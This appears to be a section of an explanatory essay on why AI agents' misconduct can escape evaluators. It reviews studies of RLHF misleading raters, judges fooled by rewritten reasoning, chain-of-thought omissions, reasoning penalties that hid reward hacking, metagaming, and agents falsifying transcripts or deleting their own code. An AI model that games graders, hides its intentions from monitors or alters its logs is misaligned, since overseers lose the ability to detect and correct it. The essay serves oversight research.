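The researchers looked inside their models with a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own models, it did little better than guessing, possibly because the models had no internal sign that their answers were wrong. A search for deception would then find nothing, even though raters were being misled.

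### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code and argue that much of the result may come from major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

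This objection is serious but not conclusive. In a version published on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, the critics say their own contrary evidence "is not comprehensive". They consider the experiment uninformative about whether, and how much, ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead paid raters.

The bugs affect how the models learned to write misleading answers more than whether people believed them. Raters approved more of the wrong outputs after training, so the experiment still provides some evidence that training hard on a flawed reward can make errors harder to spot. It is only weak evidence that standard training usually does this.

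It also tested single answers from models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, rather than long runs by agents. Someone judging an agent has much more to read than those readers did, but can often check the world state, while the readers had nothing equivalent to check. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller for agents.

Other research also suggests that human preferences can reward the wrong thing. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tended to prefer responses that matched their beliefs. Training a model to satisfy those preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. But the flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to act on, so the case doesn't show that training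 makes faults invisible.

The drawer experiment provides better evidence for agents, although a model rather than people scored the robot arm.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer could use such measurements to find out more directly whether a habit spreads because it helps with the task or because it appeals to the grader.

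### AI judges that believe the agent's account

AI judges could create the same problem as raters if developers train agents on their verdicts. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) examined how easily an agent's written reasoning can mislead them:

1. The researchers collected 800 runs by web agents on 659 tasks, such as shopping and booking accommodation. Of these runs, 300 came from AgentRewardBench.
2. They used existing labels, or labels from GPT-5 that they had validated against human judgements, to establish which runs had succeeded.
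3. They rewrote the agents' reasoning to make the runs sound more successful, but left every action and observation unchanged.
4. Nine AI judges assessed the original and rewritten versions.

Because only the reasoning differed, any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the reasoning. In one run, the agent had to select 30 March as the check-in date but clicked on 31 March. The judge noticed the mistake in the original version, but passed the run when the reasoning was rewritten to include a claim that the date was correct, even though the screenshots and the click were unchanged.

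The paper reports that false positive rates rose by up to 90% in relative terms. The most damaging kind of rewriting added 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, and changing only the style of the reasoning added 5 to 10.

A large relative increase can also come from a low starting point. The share of bad runs that o4-mini passed rose by 7.5 points, or 117%, which implies a change from about 6% to 14%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share rose by 7.8 points, or 50%, from about 16% to 23%. Claude Sonnet 4 passed more of the bad runs even though its relative increase was smaller.

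Good performance on the original runs did not predict which judges would resist the rewriting. A developer who chooses a judge by its accuracy on those runs could therefore pick one that is easy to mislead. Judges that were better at interpreting images tended to be more resistant, apparently because they relied more on the screenshots.

The researchers tried warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning, which reduced the rise in false positives from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o, and only from 36 to 32 for a smaller model, Pixtral-12B. Having the judge first list what the task required also helped, but less consistently. Giving judges more computing time reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Judges that were harder to mislead also often failed more of the runs that had succeeded, so a developer has to consider both kinds of error.

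These figures measure how easily the judges can be misled, not how often agents mislead them. Researchers rewrote the reasoning themselves and did not study why an agent might write such reasoning on its own. The judges are also old, so current ones may be harder to mislead.

In a smaller test, agents did write their own misleading reasoning, but only because their instructions encouraged it. Two versions of an agent attempted 50 web tasks, one with instructions to report problems plainly and the other with instructions to sound confident and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often, but two AI judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points.

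Advani found that agents in customer-service runs made false claims without such instructions, but that doesn't show they learned to do so because a judge rated it favorably.

A developer can avoid this weakness by hiding the agent's reasoning from a judge that only has to decide whether the task succeeded. This worked well in the phone-agent tests by Wang, Gu and colleagues. A second judge could read the reasoning separately for signs of misconduct that the first would miss.

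### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Misconduct can be hard to find in written reasoning if the model leaves out what influenced it. Researchers often test for this by giving a model a hint and seeing whether it acknowledges the hint's influence:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a different answer. The hint might say that a professor favours that answer, or that the answer comes from a stolen answer key.
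3. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the researchers count it as influenced.
4. They then check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a faithfulness rate:

influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known tests of this kind in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

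*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little relation to model size.

This doesn't show that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its acknowledgement rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the tests, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

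The definition matters a great deal. Young used a second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent the rest to three AI judges. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| What the hint was | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
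| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer expected by an automated grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest acknowledgement rate by one method and the highest by the other. A model might mention the professor, appear to work out the problem independently and then choose the professor's answer. A search for key phrases would count this as an acknowledgement, while a judge looking for the reason behind the answer might not. The mention could be enough for an evaluator who only needs a reason to investigate.

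Some of the switches may also have been due to chance, because a model can answer a hard question differently on a second attempt. Chance would account for a larger share of the switches when a hint had little effect. The supposed earlier answer changed far fewer answers than the professor's opinion did, so chance may partly explain its low rate.

Models often acknowledge things in their reasoning that they leave out of their final answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked for acknowledgements in both places across 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of them. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Using a simple keyword search, Young found references to the hint in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces and none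 of its answers. A customer who receives only an agent's closing message may therefore miss information that the developer could read in its reasoning.

### Omissions and false explanations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a model's written reasoning can omit a hint and still describe much of how the model reached its answer. They distinguish incomplete reasoning from false reasoning because no short text can list everything that happened in the network.

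They first reproduced the pessimistic result with three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint. They then replaced all the reasoning in those cases with three dots. If this changed the answer, the reasoning must have contributed to the original one. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their experiments, and in 60% in one. Further tests showed that reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, for example by steering towards the suggested answer.

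Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more attempts. They generated 128 responses per question and kept the ones that followed the hint. If *c* of *n* such responses mention it, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* responses does is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model's chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses was close to 90%. The researchers take this as evidence that many omissions come from compression. Extra attempts made little difference when hints were hidden in metadata or visual patterns.

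The 90% is less reassuring for someone reading a log, who normally has only one response. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but a single response would leave out the hint 87% of the time.

Their distinction still affects what an evaluator can conclude. An omission doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false, let alone that the model meant to hide something. But reasoning can be accurate in what it includes and still not mention a stolen answer key, so an evaluator can't conclude from the omission that the model didn't use one.

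The kind of hint may affect how often this happens. In work that Young describes, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If agents followed the same pattern, readers would often miss why an agent succeeded but would more often see what misled it. However, the tests used logic puzzles, and an agent's many actions can leave other evidence in its log.

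### Penalising the reasoning

Training can make these omissions more common, especially if it penalises a model for what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to a model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. The company analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. During the run:

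- terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common;
- the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model apparently still mentioned most of its hacks but used far fewer of the words that Google was counting, so the 61% is not a fall in the number of hacks it discussed openly. If the model produced 100 hacks at the start and, in line with the second figure, 126 at the end, it would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end. The number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

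A developer who tracked only those words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the drop, although the comparison involved only two runs and Google's measure of hacking was indirect.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes these findings and points out that Gemini models do well on a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. That ability could make it easier for training to change what they write, but the benchmark result doesn't show that they conceal anything in ordinary use.

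OpenAI had already reported this risk in 2025, in *CoT Monitoring*. In its experiments, a weaker model could detect reward hacking by reading a stronger model's reasoning. Adding the monitor's verdict to the training reward initially produced more capable and better-behaved agents. But *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, explains that with enough training pressure, models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions. A little of this training can therefore look successful and encourage a developer to continue until the monitor stops working.

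Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why. This policy removes the direct pressure to hide misconduct, but models can still develop omissions without that pressure. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that made them exploit hints more often, the models mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning less useful to monitors. The difference probably depends on what the training rewards. A penalty for mentioning shortcuts gives a model a direct reason to hide them, whereas a reward for correct answers does not.

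Models may also reason about the people or programs judging them. OpenAI calls this "metagaming" and has observed an increase in it across safety tests, tests of ability and games. Such reasoning can be harmless, but a model can't deliberately evade a monitor without it. OpenAI warns that as training continues, metagaming may not always be readable in the model's written reasoning. Evaluators who see fewer remarks about graders would then need other evidence to tell whether the model had stopped considering its graders.

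### Changing the record itself

In the cases described so far, the agent influenced only its own words and actions, and the software recorded them accurately. Some agents have also tried to remove traces of what they did. An early version of Mythos Preview, for example, used code that deleted itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale.

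The transcripts came from one serious incident, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary work. It does show that evaluators can't assume a log is accurate just because it looks complete.

Developers can reduce the risk by having a separate system write the log and store it where the agent can't change it. Evaluators can also compare the log with records kept elsewhere. A mismatch needs explaining but doesn't prove that the agent falsified anything, since the second kettle refund would have caused one too.
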